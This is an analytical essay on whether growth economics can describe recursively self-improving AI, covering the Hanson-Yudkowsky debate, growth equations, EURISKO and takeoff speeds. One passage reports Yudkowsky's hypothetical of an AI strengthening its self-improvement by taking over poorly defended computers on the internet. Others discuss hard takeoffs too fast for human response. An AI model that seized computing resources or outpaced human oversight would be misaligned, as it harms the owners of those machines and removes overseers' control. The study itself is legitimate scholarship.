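# Recursive self-improvement and the economics of growth: does an AI that rewrites its own mind escape the analysis?

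## The question and the terms it needs

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) does part or all of the work of making AI better, and the better AI then does more of that work. Writers have disagreed for almost two decades about whether economics can describe it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky holds that an AI which redesigns its own way of thinking would break the patterns that economists study, because in every economy on record inventors' minds stayed much the same while their inventions accumulated. If he is right, economists' existing equations would give misleading results. The economist Robin Hanson, and growth theorists after him, answer that a better algorithm is like other products in that it takes effort to make, further improvements tend to take more effort than earlier ones, and other people can copy it or buy it. If Hanson is right, the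 existing equations can describe a self-improving AI once they are given new numbers.

### Good's argument and its gap

Most later writers on recursive self-improvement quote Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. I. J. Good, a British mathematician then at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Since people designed the first such machine, its successor should be better still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine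 within the twentieth century.

An intelligence explosion requires the design step to repeat, which Good left implicit. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out the repetition. One AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before. Good's premises don't specify how much better each machine is or how long each step takes. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 100 on some scale, its redesign adds 10 points, the next redesign adds 5, the one after that 2.5, and so on. Ability never reaches 120, even though every machine designs a better one, as Good said it would.

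*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why the explosion may not follow: returns may diminish as ideas become harder to find, or some input that AI cannot supply may hold up the loop. J. S. Hall, writing on self-improving programs, argued on logical grounds that a mind that can build its equal is not necessarily able to improve itself without limit.

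Good had used "explosion" in this sense since *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), and one of his early versions did contain a premise about cost. Good (1962) reasoned that if people could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and "a further small percentage increase in cost" would take them to the baby Newton and beyond. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it for a larger and far more economical design. The argument depends mostly on the small percentage, which assumes that ability climbs steeply while spending barely rises. That is an empirical claim about the returns to research, and much of the later economic literature tests whether it holds.

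### Seed AI and the debate of 2008

Yudkowsky gave the idea its present vocabulary while working at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described a default scenario in which a single "seed" AI, built to improve itself, becomes superintelligent through what he then called recursive self-enhancement. He contrasted a slow takeoff, lasting months or years, with a hard takeoff, lasting weeks or hours. Hard takeoff now usually means a rise from roughly human to far beyond human ability, in hours to months, that is too fast for people to respond to. He argued that an engineer who cares about safety should plan for a hard takeoff, which he also thought was the most likely case.

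A year later, Yudkowsky (2002) defined a seed AI in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". He did not present this as a shortcut to intelligence, because a program that does not understand its own workings has nothing to bootstrap from, and he expected human programmers to dominate the early work. He described the handover from programmers to AI in stages. At first the AI does no more than an optimising compiler, which makes code run faster without changing what it does. Later it can improve a few of its own parts, then a significant share of them, with people still supplying nearly all the creativity. The AI and the programmers then come to make roughly the same kinds of improvement, though the programmers are still better at it. Later usage dropped these stages. The *Seed AI* entry on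 LessWrong, the community site where much of this discussion took place, requires that the system rewrite its own source code without human intervention.

In late 2008, Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky began debating on the blog Overcoming Bias whether a generally intelligent AI could raise its own capabilities very quickly, an event they nicknamed "foom". They also disagreed about whether a single project could pull ahead of everyone else this way. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts, along with guest contributions by Carl Shulman and James Miller. They debated again in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, according to LessWrong.

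Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the gains to itself, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He pointed out that tools that help improve other tools are common, and that when a set of them improves together rapidly, the burst usually ends soon. He counted at most three such episodes in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson explained this outcome by arguing that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, not only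 on a few big ones. He asked why a small team of AI minds should do any better.

Yudkowsky's short answer, in a comment on one of these early posts, was "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to the competitor itself or changes its structure. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the word, and that he did not see more cumulative advantage in AIs than in teams of human toolmakers. They disagreed about whether recursivity was a difference in kind or a new name for a familiar loop.

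### One term, several claims

"Recursive self-improvement" has since spread well beyond seed AI. By 2015, there were enough kinds of self-improving program for Yampolskiy to survey them in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. Ord applies the term whether people still do almost all the work or AI does all of it, whether an AI edits its own files or builds a new system, and whether the gains explode or fizzle. Cunningham and colleagues, who tentatively trace the phrase to Yudkowsky, note that some people use it for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover almost everything since the dawn of humanity. In 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserved it for a technology that has fully automated that process. Two people can therefore agree that recursive self-improvement has begun without sharing a view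 of how growth will change.

This section distinguishes four claims. A *feedback loop* exists when a system's output later becomes an input to the same system. Chips have one, because engineers design new chips with software that runs on old chips. AI has also had feedback loops for a long time. *Full automation* of AI research means that AI does all of the work. Cunningham and colleagues define a related idea, automatability, which means that AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. A laboratory might reach automatability and still employ people because of regulation or slow adoption.

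*Self-sustaining acceleration* means that the growth rate of AI capability keeps rising even though outside inputs, such as human researchers and chips, do not grow. Cunningham and colleagues define an *explosion* strictly, as capability going to infinity in a finite time. Good used the word more loosely, for a very fast rise, as most people do.

None of these guarantees the one after it. A loop can be too weak to matter. Fully automated research can slow down if new ideas become harder to find more quickly than the AI becomes better at finding them. Growth can also accelerate forever and still be finite at every date, as Ord shows. Nor does each one always require the one before it. Acceleration could begin while people still do part of the research, provided that their part does not become the constraint.

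### Growth rates, production functions and elasticities

Economists have standard quantitative tools for judging whether a loop is strong enough to accelerate. A *growth rate* is the change in something over a year divided by its starting level, so an economy that goes from 100 to 103 has grown by 3 per cent. If the rate stays constant, the level rises exponentially.

For AI, the most important level in the models is *algorithmic efficiency*, written A, which doubles when the computing power needed to reach a given AI ability halves. By one rough estimate from Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power needed to train a model to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By that measure A rose 700-fold, multiplying by about two and a half each year.

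A *production function* is a rule that gives the amount of output for any given amounts of inputs, such as how much wheat a farm can grow with a given amount of land, labour and fertiliser. The baseline model of Cunningham and colleagues links two production functions. In the first, human labour and AI capability produce improvements in algorithms. In the second, algorithmic efficiency and computing power for training produce AI capability. "Recursive" here means only that each function feeds the other.

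An *elasticity* is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. If 1 per cent more researchers produce 0.5 per cent more improvements a year, the elasticity is 0.5. If it stays at 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the number of improvements a year by only about 41 per cent. When output is proportional to an input raised to some power, the elasticity is that power.

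### The growth equation

Strip the loop down until only A is left, and the result is an equation that runs through most of the literature:

dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the speed at which efficiency rises. The constant k sets the pace, and r, the *feedback exponent*, is the elasticity of that speed with respect to A. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(r−1). If r is below 1, A keeps growing, but its growth rate falls. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises with A. This is self-sustaining acceleration, and A reaches infinity at a definite date, called a finite-time singularity.

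To see how and when these cases differ, let A start at 1 and k be 0.1 a year. Growth then begins at 10 per cent a year whatever the value of r.

| Year | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.7 | infinite |

After two years the highest and lowest values are about 3 per cent apart, less than the error one would expect in any measure of AI ability. After five years a careful observer might suspect that the curves differ. By year nine the difference is unmistakable, but the r = 2 curve is only a year from becoming infinite. With r = 2, A takes five years to double, then two and a half, then one and a quarter, while with r = 0.5 the first doubling takes a little over eight years and the second almost twelve. Because the curves start so close together, early smooth progress is poor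 evidence of which one it belongs to. To learn r, one has to study how research effort turns into improvements, rather than just extend the line.

A value of r above 1 also does not by itself mean that anything dramatic is close. With this starting point, the singularity is 1/(k(r − 1)) years away, which is 10 years for r = 2 but 100 years for r = 1.1. With r = 1.1, A is about 2.6 after nine years, hardly distinguishable from its value under exponential growth.

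Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. He treats the singularity as physicists do, as a sign that the equation stops describing the world somewhere before that date, when a limit it leaves out takes over. The equation can still fit well over a large range of capability before then. It treats improvement as continuous, so it leaves out, for example, the *generation time*, which is the time one turn of the loop takes, from an AI system to the improved one that replaces it.

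It also treats k and r as fixed. Cunningham and colleagues expect the strength of the loop to vary, so a period of acceleration could end once chips or people run short. Yudkowsky raised a more basic doubt in 2002. He argued that human culture grew exponentially while the brains producing it did not change, so its record sets neither a floor nor a ceiling for a process in which the improving intelligence also changes.

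## How rewriting one's own mind differs from reinvesting capital

### Why reinvestment alone runs down

In 1956, three years before Good first wrote of an explosion, Robert Solow published a model of growth that economists still use as the benchmark for what reinvestment can do. Capital in the model is equipment, such as looms, lorries or data centres, that people have made and use to make other things. Capital accumulation is growth from reinvesting output in more equipment while the method of production stays the same.

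With a fixed number of workers, a common version of the model makes output Y the cube root of capital K:

Y = K^(1/3)

The elasticity of output with respect to capital is therefore one third. Doubling the number of machines multiplies output by the cube root of 2, an increase of only about 26 per cent. Each new machine adds less than the one before, because the same workers have to divide their time among more machines.

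Now suppose that people reinvest 20 per cent of output every year, and that 5 per cent of the equipment wears out.

| Capital | Output | Reinvested | Worn out | Growth of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 15% a year |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 7.6% a year |
| 4 | 1.59 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 2.9% a year |
| 8 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | none |

With eight units of capital, everything that people reinvest goes on replacing worn-out machines. If they reinvested a larger share, growth would still stop, but at a higher level. If machines never wore out, capital would keep growing, but its growth rate would fall from 20 per cent a year with one unit to 5 per cent with eight. This last case is the growth equation with K in place of A and r equal to one third.

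Solow's economy has a feedback loop, since machines make output and some of that output becomes new machines, but the loop is too weak to sustain growth in output per worker. Lasting growth requires better methods of production, and Solow's model does not explain where those methods come from.

### Yudkowsky's bond

*Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains recursion with a hypothetical friend who earns $100,000 a year, spends all of it, and then agrees to buy a single $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. If he spends the $500, his cumulative earnings still grow linearly, by $100,500 a year instead of $100,000. If he uses every payment to buy more bonds, the payments themselves grow and his wealth grows exponentially. Over 50 years at the same interest rate, the original $10,000 yields $25,000 in payments if he spends them, and grows to about $115,000 if he reinvests them.

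Yudkowsky also proposed a test for whether someone has a strong loop, which is to give a friend an unexpected $10,000 and see whether his future earning power rises. It will if he habitually invests half of any money he finds, but the windfall will make no lasting difference if he buys exactly $100 of bonds each year whatever his circumstances. A friend who invests 0.1% of his earnings also has a loop, but one so weak that its effect would take a very long time to show.

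The exponential curve depends on both reinvestment and a constant rate of return. Each $10,000 buys another $500 a year, whether the friend owns one bond or a thousand. That is a fair assumption for one saver, who is too small to move the interest rate. It is false for Solow's economy as a whole, where an extra unit of capital adds only a quarter as much output when there are eight units as when there is one. The bondholder and Solow's economy both reinvest their output, but they grow differently because r is 1 for the bond and one third for the economy.

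Yudkowsky wrote the general step as a substitution. It starts with a quantity that rises with time, y = f(t), and replaces that equation with dy/dt = f(y), so that how fast y rises depends on how far it has already risen. He called this folding the curve in on itself. Folding a straight line gives an exponential, as with the bond. If y originally rises as time to the power p, folding gives the growth equation with r = p. A process that follows the square root of time becomes the slowing case, r = 0.5, and one that follows the square of time becomes the explosive case, r = 2. How growth goes after a loop is closed therefore depends on what the returns were before. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could describe a self-improving AI by solving such equations, but he used them to show why he did not expect the future to continue past trends.

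### The argument in premises

The bond shows what a new feedback loop can do to a growth curve. Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking that AI would have a new loop are mostly in two posts from December 2008, *Recursive Self-Improvement* and *Hard Takeoff*, which are part of the collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whatever did the improving in the past stayed roughly constant while its products accumulated. Natural selection improved brains, and then human brains improved technology.
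2. The algorithms a mind thinks with matter far more to what it can achieve than the knowledge and methods it picks up.
3. A seed AI can apply its ordinary problem-solving to its own algorithms, and the improved algorithms then do the next round of problem-solving.
4. Therefore growth curves from the past, which record the work of a constant improver, do not carry over to a seed AI.

This rests on a five-level scheme in which changes nearer the top have larger effects because they shape everything below them. Yudkowsky called the boundaries between levels "semi-arbitrary".

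| Level | What it covers | Its course in human history, according to Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | The process that builds the mind | Natural selection, at roughly constant strength |
| Cognitive | The algorithms that do the thinking | Roughly constant for the last ten thousand years |
| Metaknowledge | Knowledge of how to discover things, such as scientific method | A few major advances, which also fed on one another |
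| Knowledge | Facts and theories, such as how gravity works | Steady accumulation, with each discovery helping the next |
| Object | Particular tasks, such as building a bridge | Roughly exponential growth over short periods |

To show how an AI could break this pattern, Yudkowsky imagined someone asking it for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI uses the old algorithm for its own memory, it can install the new one in itself, so its work on an object-level task changes its cognitive level. The AI would then be redesigning its own mind, whereas natural selection designed the human brain. A human engineer who designs a better memory chip still has the same brain afterward.

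He supported the second premise by pointing to chimpanzees. He argued that people underrate the brain's algorithms because they cannot observe them from inside, so they credit human achievement to visible things like the scientific method. Telling a chimpanzee to test its ideas by experiment achieves nothing. He also argued from evolution that the search for better brain designs had not run into diminishing returns, at least up to the human level. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*, and the human brain is only about three times the size expected in a primate of our build. This evolutionary evidence is thin because it comes from a single lineage, which we study because it led to us.

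In a postscript to *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky questioned his earlier description of human knowledge as growing exponentially. He was not sure that humanity had learned as much since 1938 as in all the time before. Production had clearly grown exponentially, but he attributed that to physical cycles of reinvestment. If he is right, the clearest exponential growth in human history owes a good deal to capital accumulation, and we know less than the post suggests about how fast an unchanging mind accumulates knowledge.

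### Engineers who run on their own chips

*Sustained Strong Recursion* contains the most concrete version of the argument. Yudkowsky took Moore's law loosely, as a doubling of computing speed every 18 months, though strictly it concerns the number of transistors on a chip. A reader had told him that Moore's law must already be recursive because chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky applied the windfall test to this claim. He imagined that Intel's engineers in 2008 had to work with computers from 1998, or received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes. He guessed that the doubling time would rise to 19 months with the older computers and fall to 17 with the newer ones.

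He then supposed that the engineers are software running on the chips they design. They take 18 months to double the speed of their chips the first time. On the new chips they think twice as fast, so the next 18 months of work take 9 months by an outside clock. The next two doublings take 4.5 months and 2.25 months. However many doublings there are, they all fit within 36 months.

The growth equation gives nearly the same result. If engineers think at a constant speed, chip speed s grows at a constant percentage rate, so ds/dt = ks. Engineers who run at speed s get s times as much done in a month, so the equation becomes ds/dt = ks², which has r = 2 and a finite-time singularity. If the engineers moved to faster chips continuously instead of waiting for each doubling, the singularity would come after about 26 months.

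Yudkowsky did not think chips would improve without limit. He considered a case in which the engineers, by then running 64 times faster than people, made no progress for ten years of their own time. The delay would last about eight weeks by an outside clock.

The example also shows why a past trend can mislead. Moore's law may describe progress per calendar year, or progress per year that researchers spend thinking and experimenting. The two rates are the same while all researchers are human and differ only when researchers speed up, so data on past chips can't show which one the law describes. Economists face a related problem in the Lucas critique, which warns that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another. But an economist who knew that the engineers ran on their own chips could write down ds/dt = ks² as easily as Yudkowsky did. The example is therefore a much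 stronger argument against extending the old curve than against using economic models.

Hanson complained in the comments that *Sustained Strong Recursion* left out the usual items in even the simplest growth models. One of them is any input that does not speed up. Yudkowsky had assumed that the whole economy runs on the chips, with factories, robots and customers keeping pace, which he acknowledged was unrealistic. Suppose instead that half of each 18-month cycle is physical work that takes nine months however fast the engineers think. The doublings then take 18 months, 13.5, 11.25 and so on, but never less than 9. Growth ends up exponential at twice the original rate, with no singularity.

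Yudkowsky had asked anyone from Intel to correct him, and a former employee who had run an AI laboratory in the company's process engineering area replied that faster computers sped up progress almost proportionally. The quality of physical simulations limited how finely engineers could tune a chip, and computing power limited the simulations. He estimated that with computers from ten years in the future, design cycles might run hundreds of times faster. Manufacturing would gain less, because much of the work there consisted of physical experiments that computers would not speed up. These were one man's rough guesses, based on experience, and Yudkowsky answered that he had no idea the company relied so heavily on simulation. The ordinary loop, in which people use computers to design computers, was apparently stronger than he had assumed. That makes the contrast between people who use chips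 and an AI that runs on them less sharp than it first looks, at least for design.

### Programs that rewrote themselves and stopped

Some programs have already rewritten themselves. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions that a machine can run. Programmers can write an optimising compiler in the language it compiles, then have it compile itself. Yudkowsky asked why this does not lead to an ever better compiler. The main reason is that an optimising compiler makes a program faster without changing what it does. The new version finds the same optimisations as the old one, just sooner, so compiling it again changes nothing.

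A partial exception is a compiler that normally runs out of time before it has tried every optimisation, since it would get further if it were faster. Say the first round makes it 20 per cent faster. On a generous assumption, the extra speed lets it find a fifth as much improvement again, which brings the total to 24 per cent. The next round brings it to 24.8 per cent, and the total never passes 25 because each gain is only a fifth the size of the one before. The compiler does rewrite the code that does its work, so self-rewriting alone is not enough for sustained growth.

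EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built around 1980, is a harder case for Yudkowsky. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, some of which proposed new heuristics or changed existing ones, including themselves. For example, it began with a rule to investigate extreme cases and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. Lenat applied it to designing computer chips and to a war game called Traveller, in which it won the championship with a fleet it had designed, without having played a human before. Yudkowsky thought EURISKO was in one important sense more recursive than people or natural selection. Yet its improvements led to fewer and fewer further improvements, and it stalled even though Lenat stepped in to prune its rules.

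Yudkowsky thought EURISKO lacked insight. It changed its rules blindly or by simple procedures, without the abstract understanding that lets a person skip most of the possibilities. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had not addressed Lenat's own theory of what went wrong, which Hanson found plausible. That theory led Lenat to spend the following decades on Cyc, an attempt to enter a vast amount of everyday knowledge into a computer by hand. If Lenat was right, EURISKO lacked knowledge, which is low in Yudkowsky's scheme and which the program could not get by rewriting itself.

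EURISKO had access to its own rules and still stalled. Hanson concluded that, in general, being able to change one's own meta level does not bring the wisdom to change it usefully. Yudkowsky agreed about weak systems, writing that a weak AI trying to redesign itself would be like a chimpanzee trying to rewrite its own brain. Both thought an AI must reach some threshold of ability before it can usefully redesign itself, but they disagreed about what happens after that.

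### Writing, science and edited genes

Writing and science changed how people think, which is hard to reconcile with the premise that the improver stayed constant. Yudkowsky placed them at the level of metaknowledge and granted that they had altered the pace of history, but he considered their effect on the brain itself shallow. The first person to discover Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence, did not start reasoning that way as a result.

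Hanson called the scheme of levels "meta-level determinism" and tested it against history. If deeper changes matter more, he reasoned, the largest jumps in growth should coincide with the arrival of a new kind of improver, such as natural selection or human culture. Smaller jumps should coincide with changes in how an improver works, such as sex and cells in biology, or writing and science among people. He found little support for this, though he admitted that the fossil record was poor. Of the five most dramatic events in the early fossil record, perhaps two changed how evolution works, and none introduced a new improver.

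Hanson had better data from human history. The three main speed-ups in growth came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and they changed growth rates by similar amounts. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did not help farmers much. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson guessed that industry took off because of networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough.

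Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had read too much into his post, and that he had not been thinking of farming when he wrote it. He now said farming mattered because it allowed a hundred times as many brains to exist and produced surpluses that could support specialists. He also argued that population and output, which Hanson had used as his measure, are poor guides to how fast a process is finding better designs. For example, a new kind of wolf that used 10 per cent more energy to hunt 20 per cent better could replace the old kind while the total number of wolves fell.

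Hanson asked in reply why anyone should expect a deep change in the future to cause a speed-up if deep changes in the past had no particular connection with the times when everything sped up. Yudkowsky's reply on farming makes this harder to answer, because more brains and more specialists are the sort of inputs that growth economists count. His point about the wolves is sound, but the only alternative measure he offered, the time a new adaptation takes to replace an old one, was for biology. Without a measure that also covers human history, he could reject Hanson's counterexamples but could not use the same history as evidence for his own ranking. His case then depends on the mechanism, and on whether rewriting a mind has much larger effects than the changes people have made so far.

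Gene editing is a more direct test of the mechanism. A reader asked Yudkowsky whether people who edited the genes that build their brains would have the same kind of recursion as a seed AI, only with a longer cycle. He expected slow returns because people understand little about how genes affect brains, the brain is a messy starting point, and each new generation takes 18 years to grow up. He thought that raising the next generation's average IQ to 140 on today's scale would have enormous consequences by ordinary standards but would not amount to an intelligence explosion.

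By the scheme of levels, though, gene editing goes as deep as any change can, since minds would be rewriting the process that builds minds. Yudkowsky expected poor understanding and a long generation time to hold it back, and both are matters of degree. Suppose that each generation is 5 per cent better at the work than the last. If a generation takes 18 years, ability grows by less than 0.3 per cent a year. If the same process takes a week per generation, ability multiplies more than twelvefold in a year.

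Yudkowsky could accept this, because he believed that differences of degree can have drastic effects. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron releases 0.9994 others on average and grows if it releases 1.0006. He inferred from thresholds like this that a self-improving AI would almost certainly either stall or explode. But the same physics describes the reaction on both sides of the threshold. If self-improvement is like that, understanding it requires measuring the strength of the feedback loop, which economists know how to do for other kinds of research.

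### Which abstraction fits

Much of the disagreement was about method. Yudkowsky held that no earlier event resembled a self-improving AI closely enough to predict what it would do, so one had to reason from its parts and how they interact. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, Hanson answered that everyone reasons by leaving things out, and that the right things to leave out depend on the question. A hammer's length and the mass of its head matter when working out the force of its blow, while its texture and colour matter when judging its worth as decoration. A hammer may therefore be similar to a mask for someone decorating a wall but not for someone packing a toolbox. A self-improving AI would differ in its details from everything before it, as every new thing does.

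Hanson described the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario as a largely autonomous system whose capacity depends mainly on its knowledge, and which speeds up because it has gained a wider channel for feedback. He said that thousands of researchers had spent decades refining the concepts economists use for such systems, while Yudkowsky's own concepts had no such record. Hanson also noted that Yudkowsky seemed to think changes to the meta level raise growth rates while changes to the object level do not. Economists already study closely which changes raise a growth rate and which only raise a level once. In Solow's model, for instance, reinvesting a larger share of output raises income per person but not its long-run growth rate.

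In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky replied that grouping human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI as one kind of event comes close to assuming Hanson's conclusion. He contrasted two ways of predicting that Socrates will die after drinking hemlock. One is to note that Socrates is human and that humans who drink hemlock die. The other is to work out what the poison does to the junction between nerve and muscle, which would give the right answer even if nobody had drunk hemlock before. He wanted predictions about AI to be made the second way. Later in the debate, he wrote that extending old growth trends to an AI that changes its own algorithms was like applying the gas laws to a gas that has collapsed into a black hole.

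Hanson kept asking why changes to mental architecture should count as recursive when other changes should not. He argued that many important innovations had let people change something they previously had to take as given, and that each had opened the way to others, yet the growth rate had very rarely changed. He added that Yudkowsky had offered no theoretical argument for his ranking of levels. The boundaries between levels are semi-arbitrary even by Yudkowsky's account, so there is a risk of treating a level as special after the fact, because nobody has rewritten it yet.

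Yudkowsky's best reply to this is in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He said there that recursion is a way in which one version of a system differs from another, and that it makes little sense to ask whether a system simply has it. He asked instead what happens to Intel's rate of progress if its engineers get much more or much less computing power. This version of the idea does not depend on the five levels, because a large effect means a strong loop wherever in the scheme the change occurs. He said Engelbart's tools failed the test because they did not speed up the Engelbart team's engineering enough to sustain the next round of tool development.

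That reply brings Yudkowsky close to Hanson's method, since the size of such an effect is an elasticity. It also leaves a valid objection to Hanson, who was then relying mostly on a list of past speed-ups. The same kind of brain did all the inventing in those episodes, so they contain no information about what a better brain would add. An economic model can include that effect, but only if someone adds it and estimates its size. Hanson also argued that innovators usually trade their improvements instead of keeping them, and this argument does not depend on the definition of recursion.

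### A mind that cannot read itself

All of this assumes that an AI can understand its own workings. Yudkowsky's 2008 argument relied heavily on that assumption. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, he described improvements that reach down to the AI's "full understanding of its own source code". He also used this understanding to distinguish a seed AI from EURISKO, which changed itself half blindly, and from people, whose thinking is mostly opaque to them.

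The leading AI systems of 2026 are not like this. They are neural networks, whose abilities are stored in billions of numbers called weights, which a training process adjusts automatically until the network performs well. The program that runs the network is fairly short, and reading it reveals little about how the network solves a problem. The weights can be inspected, but nobody can read them like a program, and a network has no special access to their meaning just because they are its own. One reader of *Hard Takeoff* suggested in 2008 that the code of a working AI might be small and already well optimised, while its mind consisted of a mass of learned connections too complex for the AI to understand. The LessWrong entry *Recursive self-improvement* likewise says that architectures not designed for self-improvement, including neural networks, would have a harder time improving themselves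 than a seed AI.

In 2026, "self-improvement" usually means that an AI helps design and train its successor. It may write training code, prepare data, propose changes to the network's structure or run experiments. A training run then produces a new set of weights and leaves the original AI unchanged. People or other programs test whether the new system is better.

This weakens the premise that a seed AI applies its problem-solving directly to its own algorithms, because an AI that cannot follow its own reasoning cannot swap one memory algorithm for a better one, as the AI in Yudkowsky's example does. Self-improvement can still continue, though, since an AI could build better networks without understanding the ones it has, as human researchers do. Of the five levels, it would be working on the metacognitive one, which is the training process for an AI and natural selection for humans. No human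 inventor has changed the human mind at that level, so Yudkowsky can fairly say that his distinction survives.

Training a successor takes more resources and time than editing one's own code. Yudkowsky pictured an AI that understands a flaw in its code and corrects it, perhaps in minutes. An AI that trains a successor has to find out by trial whether a change helps, and each serious trial uses chips and takes time. The time between generations includes the training run and the tests that follow. This process looks much more like ordinary research and development, which economists model with production functions and in which people spend resources on uncertain projects and keep the ones that work.

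Interpretability researchers are trying to work out what the parts of a trained network do, and an AI might become better at this than they are. If it learned to read its own weights well enough to edit them deliberately, the original argument would regain much of its force. Until then, a neural network editing itself is roughly like a person who edits human genes without knowing exactly what they do. Its main advantage is that it can test many variants at once, while the person would have to wait 18 years for each child to grow up.

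## Whether self-improvement must either stall or explode

### The keyhole

An AI that trains a successor still has a feedback loop, even if it cannot read its own weights. Yudkowsky expected one of two outcomes from any such loop. In *Hard Takeoff* he argued that once an AI works on its own design, its improvements either soon stop leading to further improvements, or lead to more and more of them and the AI goes "foom". He thought a takeoff slow enough for people to follow was unlikely, because returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate, a narrow target he called a keyhole.

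Yudkowsky also expected the feedback loop to strengthen in sudden jumps. An AI might be improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years, then take over poorly defended computers on the internet or rent additional ones. Ten thousand times the computing power might speed up its self-improvement only tenfold, but every later improvement would run on all the new hardware, which could push a fading loop over the threshold. He expected another jump when an AI understood its field well enough to rewrite the standard textbook. Feedback amplifies small irregularities, so a moderate takeoff would have to stay moderate through all these jumps.

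The argument makes one claim about the shape of the curve and another about its speed. The claim about shape is that r is unlikely to be exactly 1. This is reasonable within the growth equation, and Cunningham and colleagues also describe exponential growth as a knife-edge between fizzling out and accelerating. But a loop with r close to 1 looks exponential for a very long time. A has to rise about a millionfold before its growth rate doubles if r is 1.05, or halves if r is 0.95. Starting from 10 per cent a year, growth after fifty years would be about 13 per cent in the first case and 8 per cent in the second. Growth stays exponential forever only if r is exactly 1, but a much wider range of values would keep it fairly steady for a few decades.

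The claim about speed is that a self-improving AI will not happen to improve at a pace that suits people. Whether this is true depends on k as well as r, since an exponential can double every minute or every century. One reader of *Hard Takeoff* pointed out that Yudkowsky's example of a closed loop, the reinvested bond, can grow exponentially at any rate. The reader argued that no particular rate marks the keyhole or separates fast growth from slow.

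Another reader objected that if nobody could calculate the path of a hard takeoff, as Yudkowsky had written, then he could not say that one might last an hour or a day but not six months. Yudkowsky replied that these were different problems. An astronomer may be unable to say exactly where the asteroid Apophis will go and still be able to estimate the size of the keyhole, the small region of space it would have to pass through to hit Earth on a later orbit. He compared human timescales to liveable temperatures, which seem normal to us although most of the universe is far colder or far hotter. He thought an AI would seem to us either so slow that it was stuck or so fast that it had already gone foom.

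That reply is persuasive if the AI's pace could initially be almost anything. The same reader answered that it could not, because people would do all the work of improving the AI at first, possibly for many years, and even a very intelligent AI would rely on the human economy for a while to build its parts. If so, the asteroid in Yudkowsky's metaphor starts inside the keyhole, and we can't conclude much from the keyhole's small size unless we also know how quickly the AI's pace will change.

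### Mediocre self-improvers first

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI's ability to improve itself would grow gradually. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to work out, so someone will usually build it first. Scott Alexander, reviewing the debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, quotes him applying this to self-improvement. An AI that speeds up AI research slightly will come before one that speeds it up significantly, which will come before one that speeds it up radically. Christiano accepted that runaway growth would follow, which he saw as the next, faster stage of an acceleration already under way in the world economy.

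To make the claim testable, Christiano predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling now takes roughly 25 years. If world output followed the growth equation with r = 2, a four-year doubling would be followed by a two-year doubling and then a one-year doubling, and the singularity would come eight years after the four-year doubling began. Under that equation, his prediction fails only if r is above 3. One can therefore expect both a gradual takeoff in his sense and an explosion. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how much warning people would get.

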